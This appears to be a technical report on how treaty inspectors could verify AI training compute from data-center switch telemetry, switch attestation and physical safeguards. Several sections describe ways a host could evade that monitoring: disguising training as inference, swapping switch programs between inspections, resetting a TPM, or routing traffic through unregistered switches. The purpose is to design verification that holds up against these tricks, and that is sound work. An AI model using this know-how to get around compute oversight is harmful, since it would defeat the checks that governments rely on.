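For the 32,768-card cluster, a reasonable plan would combine counters on every port with a small sample of packets. If each switch stored every port's sent and received byte counts every 10 milliseconds, at 8 bytes per count, the cluster would produce about 14 terabytes a day. NVIDIA's telemetry files use about 900 bytes per reading, which would raise the total to 1.5 petabytes a day unless the collector compressed them first.

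The table shows what sampling would add, with every link full and 100 bytes per report.

| Packets reported | Reports per second | Data per day | Collectors like AmLight's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.2 trillion | 10 exabytes | 585,000 |
| 1 in 1,024 | 1.1 billion | 9.9 petabytes | 570 |
| 1 in 65,536 | 18 million | 150 terabytes | 9 |
| 1 in 1,048,576 | 1.1 million | 10 terabytes | 1 |

A rate between 1 in 65,536 and 1 in about a million therefore seems practical for permanent use. At the higher rate, the sample would miss a one-gigabyte transfer about 2 percent of the time. At the lower rate, the samples and port counters together would total about 24 terabytes per day, which fits on one large hard drive.

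The switches should use INT-XD and choose packets by a shared hash, as PINT does, so that all the switches on a route report the same packets. Many switches can already sample packet headers, but not all can add the delay and queue measurements. Without these, the sample would still show which servers were communicating.

The inspector could also pick one switch at random and raise its sampling rate to 1 in 1,024 packets for an hour. At full load, this would add about 3 million reports per second, enough to occupy two collectors, and would produce about one terabyte of data over the hour.

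## What would the records tell an inspector about the computation?

Records of which servers exchanged data, when and how much would let an inspector recognize an ordinary large training job, count its chips, time its steps and estimate the size of its model to within a factor of about six. With a reliable list of the chips, the inspector could also calculate an upper limit on the total computation. The records would not show the model's training data or purpose. They would also be unreliable evidence about some other workloads, including reinforcement learning and language models that run on many servers at once to answer users.

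### The traffic of one training step

Developers divide the training of a large model among chips in several ways, and each produces different traffic. With data parallelism, full copies of the model, called replicas, sum their gradients at every step. With pipeline parallelism, each chip or server holds a few layers of the model and passes its results to the next. With tensor parallelism, several chips split a single layer.

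Tensor parallelism needs the most frequent communication. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small model that exchanges about 50 megabytes every 1.5 to 3 milliseconds. Developers therefore normally keep this traffic on the scale-up network, so the scale-out switches carry mainly pipeline and gradient traffic.

The replicas often add their gradients by a method called ring all-reduce. Each of *N* replicas divides its gradients into *N* pieces and sends one piece to its neighbor in the ring. The neighbor adds its own numbers to that piece and passes it on. After *N* − 1 rounds, each replica holds one finished piece, and another *N* − 1 rounds distribute the finished pieces to everyone. Each replica therefore sends

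2 × (*N* − 1)/*N* × the size of the gradients.

A model with 70 billion parameters and 2 bytes per gradient has 140 gigabytes of gradients. With 64 replicas, the traffic per step is

2 × 63/64 × 140 GB ≈ 276 GB per replica.

If each replica spans 64 chips, the job uses 4,096 chips, and each one sends about 4.3 gigabytes per step. (The earlier estimate for DeepSeek-R1 counted the gradients only once, so a ring would almost double it.)

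At 400 gigabits per second, a chip needs at least 86 milliseconds to send its 4.3 gigabytes. If a step takes 10 seconds, the link is busy less than 1 percent of the time. Counters with 10-millisecond windows would show a clear burst in every step, while a one-minute average would show an almost idle link. The bursts often last longer and reach lower data rates than this, because the chips start sending some gradients while still calculating others.

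The total amount of data sent does not depend much on how the chips add up their gradients. Avesani and colleagues also describe a tree, in which gradients travel up to one chip and the result travels back down. Together, the chips send the same amount as in a ring, but how much each chip sends depends on its place in the tree.

### What volume, timing and partners imply

The table shows what an inspector could conclude from genuine records of the traffic between each pair of chips.

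| Quantity | Evidence in the records | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Step time | Interval between bursts | A close measurement |
| Chips in the job | Ports that exchange data, directly or through others | A count, if the cabling map is right |
| Number of replicas | Chips in each gradient exchange | A count for simple rings, less certain otherwise |
| Model size | Bytes per step | A range, or a check on a declared size |
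| Tokens per step | Size of pipeline transfers | Tokens multiplied by the model's width |
| Training data and purpose | None | None |

The range for model size is wide because different models can produce the same traffic. A developer may use 1, 2 or 4 bytes for each gradient. Some training methods also divide the weights among the replicas, which must collect them before using them. These methods typically move three times the model's size in each step instead of two. The 276 gigabytes in the example could therefore come from a model with between 23 billion and 140 billion parameters. The range would be wider if the inspector did not know whether the switches were summing gradients.

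An inspector can narrow down what the computation was if the host declares the model's size, number format and training method. The inspector can then calculate the expected traffic and check the records for a mismatch. Training traffic is regular enough to make this plausible. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) reports that in real traces the network is in a steady state, with stable transfers between the same chips, 98.8 percent of the time. In simulations the figure was above 99 percent for ordinary models and about 97.5 percent for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few specialized parts of the model.

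Mixture-of-experts models are harder to check for two reasons. First, the volume of some of their traffic depends on where the model sends each token, as *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) points out. Second, gradient traffic reflects all the model's parameters, whereas the amount of computation depends on the smaller number used for each token.

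An inspector can't work out the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) from gradient traffic, because the gradients are the same size whether a step covers a thousand tokens or a million. Pipeline traffic is more informative because the size of a transfer, according to Avesani and colleagues, is the number of tokens times the width of the model's layers times the bytes per value. But the inspector also needs to know the width, since a transfer of 50 megabytes could contain 32,768 tokens for a model of width 768 or 3,072 tokens for one of width 8,192.

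Computing speed also limits the number of tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. At that rate, 4,096 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second could process at most about 39 million tokens in a 10-second step of the 70-billion-parameter model. The true number could be much lower, because chips may wait for each other or repeat work.

An inspector would learn only a little about the training data from storage network records. Cankaya notes that a tap on this network could observe which datasets the chips read and which checkpoints (saved copies of the model) they write, but switch records omit the content. Even the amount of text is hard to measure, because it is small compared with the checkpoints. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster designed for training jobs that write checkpoints of several terabytes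 every hour, while a dataset of 300 billion tokens, at two bytes per token, takes up only 600 gigabytes. The regular checkpoints would still be a useful sign of training, since a system that only answers users has no new weights to save.

### A ceiling on the total computation

Agreements about AI training often refer to the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The inspector can estimate the most that a cluster could have performed from the number of chips, their speed and the time. For 8,192 chips at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second over 30 days,

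8,192 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This calculation uses a typical speed for NVIDIA's H100 chip training with 16-bit numbers, so the result is an estimate, not a strict limit. Konishi and colleagues measured between 7.1 × 10¹⁴ and 8.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per H100 in unofficial runs of a training benchmark, and they give the chip's peak as 1.98 × 10¹⁵. At the highest measured speed, the total would be 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An inspector who wants a true ceiling should use the peak, which would give 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

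The choice of speed matters for judging whether a training run reached a legal threshold. A United States executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP until the government rescinded it in January 2025 (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). The 8,192 chips would need almost a year to reach that threshold at the typical speed, but only 71 days at the peak.

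Switch records show how long the computation ran and help the inspector count the chips. They don't identify the type of chip, which matters because newer chips are several times faster than the H100, so the inspector also needs an inventory. It should include every chip in the building, not just those that sent traffic through the switches, because leaving chips out could make the ceiling on computation too low.

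An inspector could find it hard to measure how long a training run lasted. *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* reports that Meta's training of Llama 3 suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about eight per day. Traffic records would show many short jobs, and the inspector would have to decide which ones belonged to the same run. The end of a job is also poor evidence that training has finished. In the project that Konishi and colleagues studied, jobs that users canceled accounted for 73.5 percent of the time that jobs occupied chips, often because the developers had set a generous limit and stopped when the model was good enough.

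Two successive jobs with identical traffic could be training one model, with the second job continuing from a checkpoint, or two separate models. A cautious inspector would add together the computation of all similar jobs unless the host can show they trained different models. This can only overstate a model's total, which is the safer error for a ceiling.

### Recognizing training jobs from switch records

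*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists network switches among the devices whose measurements could help tell workloads apart. The best evidence that this can work comes from *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a system that researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud built to find faults in customers' training jobs without access to the customers' software. An inspector would be in a similar position, except that these customers had no reason to hide anything.

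LLMPrism starts with flow records, which switches provide by copying parts of packets to a separate server. Each record contains a flow's start time, duration, size, source, destination and route. The software puts any two chips that exchange data into the same group. It then merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers, because chips in one server may exchange data over links that the switches don't cover.

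LLMPrism uses long pauses between flows to separate training steps, then identifies the type of parallelism from the flow sizes within each step. Pipeline transfers between two chips all have the same size, while gradient exchanges produce flows of several sizes. The end of each gradient exchange marks the end of a step, which gives a timeline for every chip.

LLMPrism identified 19 training jobs from one minute of records on a cluster of 2,880 chips, and the users confirmed the result. It also classified every communicating pair correctly in five jobs of 1,024 chips each. In another test on 1,024 chips, its timeline was within 0.3 percent of measurements taken inside the servers.

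These are strong results for ordinary training, but Jiang and colleagues tested LLMPrism only on training jobs. The tests therefore don't show how often it would misclassify inference (the use of a finished model) as training, and they didn't include any attempts at deception.

The grouping method makes it easier for a host to overstate a job's size than to understate it, which is useful for an inspector. A single flow between two unrelated jobs is enough to merge them. To make one large job look like two small ones, the host would have to falsify the records or use a route without records for the gradients that the job's parts have to exchange.

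Whether an inspector could copy this method depends on what the switches record. The counters for each sender-receiver pair in the earlier P4 example would be enough to group the chips and time the steps. Sampling one packet in 65,536 would also reveal the groups, because each chip in the 70-billion-parameter example sends about a million packets per step, and about 16 of them would be sampled. But samples would not show whether two flows were exactly the same size, and LLMPrism needs this information to identify the type of parallelism.

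Byte totals for whole ports or groups of switches are much less useful. Konishi and colleagues had byte counts from the switches in their cluster of 800 H100 chips, but could not assign them to individual jobs because each count covered half the cluster. In one case, a job on six servers inflated the count for a job on 32 servers. Counts for each port would have separated the two jobs, but only for someone who already knew which servers each job used.

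The network cards' counters in the same cluster showed peaks of 19 to 23 gigabytes per second on each port, both directions combined. These were one-minute averages, and Konishi and colleagues warn that the true peaks may have been higher.

### MIRI's bandwidth experiment

The clearest published comparison of training and inference traffic comes from a July 2026 prototype that Sarbakysh and Moskvin built under the supervision of a MIRI researcher. The prototype connected two servers, each with two A100 chips, over a 100-gigabit Ethernet link.

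One training job fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters for 400 steps, and a similar job used a small mixture-of-experts model. Training traffic averaged 1 gigabyte per second, as mentioned earlier, and measured 2 to 3 gigabytes per second in another comparison. The inference job, which averaged 10 kilobytes per second, used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to answer text requests. Image generation produced up to about 700 kilobytes per second, and video generation had longer quiet periods between bursts.

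Sarbakysh and Moskvin concluded that a limit of 1 megabyte per second would separate the two kinds of work on their equipment. Loading a model into the chips exceeded this limit even during permitted inference. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes, 70 times the 2 gigabytes they propose allowing per hour. They suggest exempting rare bursts or having a server that the inspector trusts check the weights first.

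The experiment that found a 100,000-fold difference between training and text inference does not show how much traffic inference produces when a model spans several servers. According to the description of its methods, the 70-billion-parameter model ran on one server, so the experiment compared training that two servers shared with inference that one server could do alone. This is a fair test of a rule that confines each copy of a model to one server.

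The limit would also need to change for a production cluster. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe it as specific to their models and cluster, and they estimate that a group of 72 chips serving DeepSeek-R1 would need about 1.4 megabytes per second just for the text going in and out.

They also acknowledge other limits. Their models were small, and the links inside their servers were about 20 times slower than those in a typical training server. They did not test non-AI work such as weather simulation, or common ways of making inference more efficient. The experiment supports a rule about volume, but it took readings only every 15 seconds, so it offers little evidence on whether training can be recognized by its rhythm.

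### Evidence from the chips themselves

Researchers have tested classification more thoroughly with measurements from AI chips than with network records. Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on nine readings that NVIDIA chips provide once per second, including power, temperature, memory use and traffic between the chip and its server. The dataset covered 1,404 runs on nine chip models. The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy.

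They also tried to defeat the classifier with 20 families of disguises. On disguises that were new to it, the classifier was right 95.2 percent of the time on average, excluding those designed with knowledge of how it worked, which it detected between 43 and 87 percent of the time. It did best on training spread over several chips, which it detected at least 99.6 percent of the time, though no test used more than eight chips.

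The classifier wrongly labeled about 3 percent of non-training periods as training, which would produce many false alarms in a large cluster. If the errors were evenly spread, it would flag about 250 chips in every 30-second period in a cluster of 8,192 chips running only inference. An inspector would therefore have to look for large groups of flagged chips, and could use switch records to check whether those chips were communicating with each other.

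The host controls the software that produces these readings, so Rahman and Tajdari assume hardware that prevents tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoid that assumption by using a probe around a chip's power cables. On the one H200 chip they tested, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, using five-second recordings of models it had not been trained on. In both studies, the hardest workload to detect was training that changes only a small share of the weights, mixed with inference, although an extra rule raised Gargiulo and Kulp's detection rate for it to at least 98 percent.

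An inspector who has the host's declaration could also check the records against it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a detector that is trained only on the declared work and flags anything different, so it needs no examples of forbidden training. The same method could work with switch records, especially for a declared training job, whose traffic is regular. Declared inference would be harder to check because its traffic changes with users' requests.

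### Workloads that blur the difference

Inference that spans many servers is the most serious challenge to a simple traffic limit. Some operators use one group of chips to read a user's prompt and another to write the answer. The first group has to send the second its KV cache, a store of intermediate results for the text so far. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) calculates that the cache for a 4,000-token request to Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters takes up 1.3 gigabytes. One such request per second would produce as much traffic as Sarbakysh and Moskvin's training job, more than 1,000 times their limit.

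Systems can reuse or compress caches, so actual traffic may be lower. *To Keep or Not to Keep* (2026) reports between 171 and 394 gibibytes per hour between servers on a small cluster, or about 50 to 120 megabytes per second, depending on how the cache is managed. That is still at least 50 times the limit. *CALVO* (2026) predicts that inference with heavy network traffic will become a mainstream workload, which would make a limit based on volume alone steadily less useful.

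Traffic records for each pair of chips should still help an inspector distinguish training from inference. During inference, a KV cache travels mostly in one direction, from the chips that process prompts to those that generate answers, and at times that depend on users. In a ring all-reduce during training, each chip sends as much as it receives, at regular intervals. Mixture-of-experts inference looks more like training, because many chips exchange data with each other at once. But *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) puts these exchanges at only a few megabytes each, compared with gigabytes for a large gradient exchange. None of the studies described here tested whether an inspector could make this distinction on a production cluster.

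Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it is partly inference. The model generates many answers, a scoring system rates them, and a smaller amount of ordinary training adjusts the weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that bandwidth limits may not work for reinforcement learning, but did not test it. One possible sign is that the chips generating answers need new weights after every adjustment or every few. For a 70-billion-parameter model, an inspector might notice repeated one-way transfers of about 140 gigabytes, whereas an ordinary inference system loads its weights only occasionally. Until someone tests this, a treaty that limits reinforcement learning should count the chips that generate answers toward the ceiling on computation.

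Training methods in which the replicas rarely communicate produce far less traffic. The one that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested still stood out clearly from inference, but they expect that further advances could evade such limits.

Packet spraying, in which each packet takes its own route, should cause little trouble if the inspector uses records from the leaf switches. All of a network card's packets pass through its leaf switches whatever route they take afterwards, so the counts for each pair remain complete as long as the records cover every plane. Records from a single spine switch would contain only a fraction of each exchange.

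Encryption also leaves most of this evidence intact, since the switches record headers, sizes and times instead of content. An encrypted tunnel could hide the original addresses, but a switch could still count the traffic between the tunnel's two ends. If each server has its own tunnels, the inspector would lose very little. Traffic totals might not identify a particular model, however. *FLINT* (2026), a study of phones and other devices that train a model together over a 5G network, found that coarse traffic statistics could not distinguish modern families of models, although a data center is a very different setting.

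The larger the rack, the more an inspector would miss by having no records of the work inside it. A rack of 72 chips would need more than nine years to match one month of work by 8,192 chips of the same type, so for conventional racks the missing records mainly affect the monitoring of small models and fine-tuning. A pod of 9,000 such chips could do the same work in less than a month, so the inspector would need measurements from the chips or their power supply.

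### What latency and queue data add

Byte counts show how long an exchange took but not why. Suppose the chips in the 70-billion-parameter example take 200 milliseconds to send their gradients instead of 86. The network was probably congested if the switches recorded long queues, but if the queues were empty, the chips were probably still calculating while they sent. An inspector could use the queue records to judge how much of each step the chips spent on computation, and so better estimate the total, although the ceiling would stay the same.

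In one job that Konishi and colleagues measured, six of a server's ports reached about 19 gigabytes per second while the other two stayed near 8. The researchers had not collected congestion marks or pause counts, so they could not say whether congestion caused the difference.

An inspector who has only port totals, without records of which servers exchanged data, could also use queue lengths to tell some kinds of exchange apart. In a ring, each chip receives data from one neighbor, and a single sender cannot normally fill the queue for a port that is as fast as its own link. A long queue at a server's port therefore suggests that several others were sending to it at once, as happens in mixture-of-experts models. The signal would be weaker on networks that keep queues short by adjusting the senders' speed.

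The queue number may also be informative. *DualPath* (2026) describes an inference system that puts KV-cache traffic in a low-priority queue and reserves about 99 percent of the bandwidth for the model's other communication. A record that includes the queue number would distinguish the two kinds of traffic, but the host assigns packets to queues, so the number is in effect a label the host chose.

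LLMPrism reached its results without queue data, and none of the classification studies above measured how much queue data would improve accuracy. If the switches can supply only one kind of record, byte counts for each pair of chips would be a better choice than queue data.

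## Can an inspector know which program a host's switch is running?

An inspector can probably check which operating system some switches started with, but no maker appears to document a way to prove which program a switch's forwarding chip is running. Attestation, the usual method of checking a switch's software, also relies on the owner to protect the switch from tampering, and under a treaty the owner is the host.

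### From source code to silicon

Suppose both parties approve the byte-counting program described earlier. Before it runs, the code passes through a compiler, a driver and several other pieces of software and hardware, and a change in any of them could make the counts false.

| Link | What the inspector would have to check | Who controls it now |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | That it is the approved text | Both parties |
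| Compiler | That it translates the code faithfully | The chip maker; anyone can examine Tofino's |
| Binary file | That it matches the inspector's own compiled copy | The host stores it |
| Boot firmware | That it is an approved version | The switch maker writes it, the host installs updates |
| Operating system | That it is an approved version and nobody has altered it | The switch maker or the SONiC project writes it, the host installs it |
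| Driver | That it loads the approved binary and nothing else | The chip maker writes it, the host runs it |
| Chip firmware | That it is an approved version | The chip maker writes it, the host installs updates |
| Table entries and settings | That they match the agreed ones in the chip itself | The host's control plane |
| Silicon | That the chip follows the published design, with no hidden circuits | The chip maker and its factory, then the host |

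The parties can agree on the compiler and the binary before anyone visits the data center. With reproducible compilation, each side compiles the same source code with the same compiler version, and both should get identical files. They then record the file's hash, which would change if even one bit of the file changed, as the approved value. Compilers often write the date or a folder name into their output, so the parties may have to standardize these first. No published test appears to show whether Tofino's compiler produces identical files.

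The parties would need a separate approved hash for each chip model and compiler version. For a Broadcom chip, Broadcom would also have to give both sides its compiler.

Two identical files show that neither side altered the result, but both could contain the same compiler error. *P4Testgen* (2022), which presents a tool for testing P4 programs, cites earlier work on finding bugs in compilers for packet processing (Gauntlet) and on checking P4 programs while they run (DBVal). An inspector could use such tools, but a deliberate change would be harder to detect than a bug. For example, someone could alter the compiler so that the program skips packets with one value in a 32-bit header field. A test packet with a random value in that field would have about a 1 in 4 billion chance of revealing this.

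### What secure boot does

When a switch starts, its ordinary processor runs the boot firmware, which loads a boot loader. The boot loader loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel starts the driver and the rest of the control plane.

With secure boot, each program checks the digital signature on the next one before running it. According to NVIDIA, if the signature is missing or wrong, the firmware rejects the code and the system stops or shows a warning. NVIDIA says its SN5600 Spectrum Ethernet switch blocks any software that NVIDIA has not signed, from the boot firmware to the operating system.

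Secure boot protects the owner against intruders, but it gives an inspector little evidence. The check happens inside the switch, and nobody outside receives proof of the result. Any version with a valid signature passes, which may include an old one with a known flaw. The owner may also be able to turn secure boot off. Dell tells owners of its SONiC switches to enable it in the firmware settings, and some of these switches do not support it.

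Secure boot could even hinder an inspector. If the parties wanted to use an operating system they had both compiled, the holder of the signing key, such as NVIDIA, would first have to sign it.

### Attestation, step by step

Attestation gives someone outside the switch a signed list of what it loaded. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024), published by the IETF as RFC 9683, describes how to do this for switches and routers. The method relies on a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip that stores measurements and holds signing keys that should never leave it.

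1. At the factory, the maker equips the TPM with two keys and certifies both with the switch's serial number. One key identifies the switch, and the other signs only attestation statements.
2. As the switch starts, each program calculates the hash of the next one and sends it to the TPM before running it. The switch also keeps a log of these hashes.
3. The inspector's computer sends the switch a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before.
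4. The TPM signs the nonce together with its stored measurements. Engineers call the signed result a quote.
5. The inspector's computer checks the signature and the nonce, confirms that the log agrees with the measurements, and compares each hash in the log with the expected value for the approved software.

The nonce prevents the host from recording a good answer and resending it later. It can be up to 32 bytes long, so the host could not prepare answers to every possible nonce. The inspector should also reject answers that arrive late, because the host could otherwise delay the request until it had restarted the switch with the approved software.

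The TPM does not store each measurement separately. It combines them in a register that starts at a fixed value, such as zero:

after the firmware: *R*₁ = hash(0, hash of the firmware)

after the boot loader: *R*₂ = hash(*R*₁, hash of the boot loader)

after the kernel: *R*₃ = hash(*R*₂, hash of the kernel)

If the host altered the boot loader, both *R*₂ and *R*₃ would change. The altered software could not restore the correct value by sending another measurement, because it would have to find an input that produces that hash. The register returns to its starting value only when the switch restarts. An inspector can therefore trust the unsigned log, because any false entry would make the log inconsistent with the register.

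The whole chain depends on the code that takes the first measurement. Fedorkow and colleagues say the inspector has to assume this code is correct, because no earlier program checks it. They suggest that makers could store it in memory that nobody can change.

The expected values are easy to determine for the early stages, because the firmware, boot loader and kernel always run in the same order. Once the operating system is running, programs can start in a different order each time, and a register may combine the hashes of thousands of files, so the inspector's computer has to check every entry in the log.

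### Which AI switches support attestation

NVIDIA documents attestation in most detail for the scale-up network. According to NVIDIA, the switch tray in its GB200 racks can produce signed measurements of the processor's boot firmware, the management controller's software and the firmware of the NVSwitch chips, which carry traffic between GPUs. A TPM covers the operating system's boot loaders and some firmware settings.

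An inspector could so far check only some of these against official values. According to NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements*, the company supplies expected values for the tray's boot firmware and secure boot policy, but not for the boot loaders and kernel. The inspector would receive a signed hash of the kernel but would have to find the correct value independently, for example by installing the same release on a switch in their own laboratory and measuring it there.

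For InfiniBand switches, NVIDIA says that the operating system records the firmware, boot loader, kernel and secure boot policy in a TPM.

The evidence is weaker for Ethernet. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the NVLink 6 switch chip and several network cards as supporting attestation, but no Spectrum chip. The SN5600 has documented secure boot, but its support for attestation is unconfirmed. A treaty that relied on programs in the network cards would be in a slightly better position, because the list includes the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 cards.

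NVIDIA's trays follow the same principle as RFC 9683 but deliver the results through different interfaces, so an inspector could not assume that one program would work with every maker's switches. Employees of Juniper, Cisco and the United States National Security Agency wrote the RFC. Cisco's involvement suggests interest in the method, but it is unconfirmed whether Cisco's and Arista's AI switches support it. A government that distrusts the United States would probably want its own experts to examine the method before relying on it.

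### Why attestation misses the forwarding program

Fedorkow and colleagues' method is meant to show that a switch's software was authentic when the switch started, and does not continuously check running software. The forwarding program and table entries reach the chip only after the operating system starts. The TPM stores only what software on the processor sends it and cannot read the forwarding chip's memory.

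Even where NVIDIA attests a switch chip's firmware, as in the GB200 tray, the measurement covers a file that NVIDIA wrote, not the forwarding tables or telemetry settings that the host adds later.

Linux can partly solve this by hashing files before the system uses them and adding the hashes to the TPM. Fedorkow and colleagues include this function for programs that start after the operating system. A switch maker could extend it to the forwarding program by providing a driver that accepts only files that Linux has already hashed. The signed log would then show which binary the driver had loaded.

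This design, inferred from how the TPM works, would also expose temporary program changes. Replacing a Tofino program can interrupt traffic for as little as 50 milliseconds, so a host could run its own program between two inspections and reload the approved one before the second. But each load would change the TPM's register, and the host could not undo this without restarting the switch, which would interrupt its traffic for much longer.

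The design would fail if the host found another way to write to the chip. Someone with the administrator's password might bypass the driver, or use a flaw in it to change its code in memory, which a hash of the original file would not reveal. The maker would have to prevent both while still letting the host manage its network.

Table entries are harder to attest because they change for ordinary reasons, such as a broken link, so no single hash is always correct. Researchers have built a prototype for SONiC that hashes the switch's network configuration and adds the result to a TPM. But such software measures the configuration held by the operating system, which might differ from the entries in the forwarding chip.

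The parties could reduce this problem by keeping the inspector program simple. The byte-counting program uses no table to choose its counters, so the inspector would mainly need to check the settings, such as the packet generator's interval. These should never change, so one approved hash would be enough.

### Research on attesting the data plane

*A Case for Remote Attestation in Programmable Dataplanes* (2022) proposes adding attestation to P4 so that switches can produce evidence about their own state that other parties can check against a policy.

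In April 2023, a student at Illinois Tech built a prototype that can run any P4 program written for BMv2, a standard software switch. BMv2 runs on an ordinary computer, so the student could add functions that read the switch's configuration and state. A manufacturer would have to build equivalent functions into a forwarding chip.

The prototype's developers tested it later that year on a university network and on FABRIC, a large research network. They checked that the switch behaved correctly and measured how much traffic it could handle. The prototype runs on a software switch, which is thousands of times slower than a chip that forwards 100 terabits per second, so these tests cannot establish the overhead of attestation on such a chip. As of October 2026, no published work appears to have measured the overhead of attesting the whole program and its tables on a chip that fast.

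In 2024, the group tested the prototype on a re-creation of the "Athens Affair", in which intruders secretly altered the software of mobile phone exchanges in Greece to listen to officials' calls. The case is a warning for a treaty because the phone company ran genuine equipment from a reputable maker and still did not know what its exchanges were doing.

Illinois Tech also developed a version for existing switches, in which programmable network cards repeatedly request a switch's configuration and check the replies. But the switch's own operating system supplies the replies, so a modified operating system could report the approved configuration while the switch uses another.

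A demonstration at the University of Amsterdam also relied on switches to report their own firmware accurately. In *Programmable & Trustworthy Data Paths for Sovereign Network Services* (Dalgkitsis, Zerna Torres and colleagues, 2025), software switches wrote their maker, location and firmware version into passing packets. When the team installed firmware with a known flaw on one switch, the switch reported the new version, so the network moved traffic to a more trusted route. Nothing in the described system would have stopped the switch from reporting the old version instead.

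A P4 program cannot read its own instructions or tables, so it cannot prove its identity to an inspector by reporting them. It could instead hold a secret key and use it to answer the inspector's challenges. Singh and colleagues describe a program that lets a switch agree on an encryption key with another device, so the necessary calculations are possible. But the host's driver can read the memory where the program keeps the key, so the host could give a copy to a different program.

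Reliable attestation would need a key in the chip's hardware and circuits that hash the program and tables in the memory where the chip uses them. NVIDIA's support for attestation on its NVLink 6 switch chip suggests that such a key is practical. Hashing the program and tables as well would probably require a new chip design.

### When the owner is the suspect

Attestation works only if the signing keys remain secret, the manufacturer is honest and nobody interferes with the hardware. Fedorkow and colleagues advise the owner to protect the switch physically, because someone could move its TPM to a counterfeit switch, which would then be hard to distinguish from the real one. A host that wanted to cheat would have years of private access to do this.

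The host might be able to deceive the inspector without opening the switch. It could keep a genuine switch in another room, connected only to the management network, to respond correctly to every challenge while an unregistered switch carried the cluster's traffic. Attestation under RFC 9683 proves which device responded, but not where the device is or which cables are plugged into it, so the inspector would have to check the cables too.

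A host could also attack the connection between the processor and the TPM, which is a separate chip in NVIDIA's switch tray. With the right tools, the host could reset the TPM without restarting the switch, then send the TPM the hashes of the approved software. The TPM would sign these hashes as if the switch had loaded that software. A security chip built into the processor would make this attack harder, although a government laboratory might still extract the signing key.

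In 2019, security researchers disclosed that an attacker with administrator access could disable the hardware that checks startup software in many Cisco network devices.

The manufacturer has even more power than the host to deceive an inspector. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that the company vouches for its devices' identities and supplies the expected measurements. If NVIDIA certified a false key or approved altered firmware, the inspector's checks would still succeed. A Chinese inspector might suspect that the United States had pressured NVIDIA to do this, and an American inspector could have the same worry about a Chinese switch maker.

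The parties could rely less on the manufacturer's certificates by adding their own. Fedorkow and colleagues allow owners to install local keys, for example after inspecting a device in a secure location. Technicians from both sides could be present when the TPM creates a new key, and both could sign the key's certificate. But the parties would still have to trust the TPM to keep the key secret, and they would need a reliable source of expected measurements.

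### Seals, cameras and random teardown

An inspector could respond by making physical tampering risky. Nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras to detect tampering with equipment between visits. Nobody appears to have published a trial of such measures on an AI cluster's switches, so the scheme below is an inference.

The inspector would start before the switches are installed. Suppose the cluster needs 256 leaf switches and the host buys 276. The inspector picks 20 at random to take apart, then assigns the rest to positions at random. If the host had altered 32 of the switches, enough to serve a secret job on 4,096 chips, the inspector would have about a 92 percent chance of picking at least one of them to take apart. Assigning positions at random would also scatter any altered switches across the cluster, making them much less useful to the host.

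These odds assume that taking a switch apart always reveals the alteration. If it did so for only 30 percent of altered switches, the chance of detection would fall to about half. A replaced circuit board or an extra chip might be easy to find, but a small change inside the forwarding chip could be extremely hard. Experts can photograph a chip's circuits layer by layer, which destroys the chip, and compare several chips to see whether one is different. Checking whether all of them contain the same hidden circuit would require the maker's design files and an enormous amount of work.

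After installation, seals on the case would show whether someone had opened a switch, and a camera could record anyone who approached the rack. Technicians could still replace the SN5600's power supplies and fans while it is running, without breaking a seal on the main case. The host might object to cameras near its AI servers, but it could reduce what they record by putting the switches in separate locked cabinets.

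The inspector would also need to remove a few switches from service each year, since the first teardown cannot reveal later tampering. The host may object to this more than to the examination of new switches, because a used switch's storage can contain logs and network addresses. Erasing the storage would protect that information but could also destroy altered software. Instead, the two sides could examine the storage together at the data center, and the inspector could take away only the rest of the hardware.

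Random replacement works best against a host that alters some of its switches. It offers little protection if the manufacturer has put the same hidden function in every unit, because the replacements would contain it too. Using switches from two manufacturers in rival countries would help only if both kinds measured the same traffic, and it would make the cluster more expensive and complex. Cankaya's rule against trusting chips that the inspector's own side did not make would still exclude at least one of the two kinds.

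## Can false or missing records be caught?

An inspector can catch a false or missing traffic count by comparing the host's records with a measurement that the host doesn't control. Signatures show which switch sent a record, but not whether the record is true. The inspector gets better evidence by comparing the counts at both ends of each cable and by placing independent counters on randomly chosen links. These checks can't find traffic on a cable that isn't connected to any monitored device.

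### The formats assume an honest operator

The *In-band Network Telemetry (INT) Dataplane Specification* defines the source, the transit switch and the sink each as "a trusted entity" and places all three "under the same administration". This is reasonable for a company looking for faults in its own network. Brockners and colleagues make the same assumption in the standard for IOAM, the IETF's similar system, because the operator selects the devices, monitors them and controls access to them. They also warn that any device on a packet's route can falsify its IOAM data.

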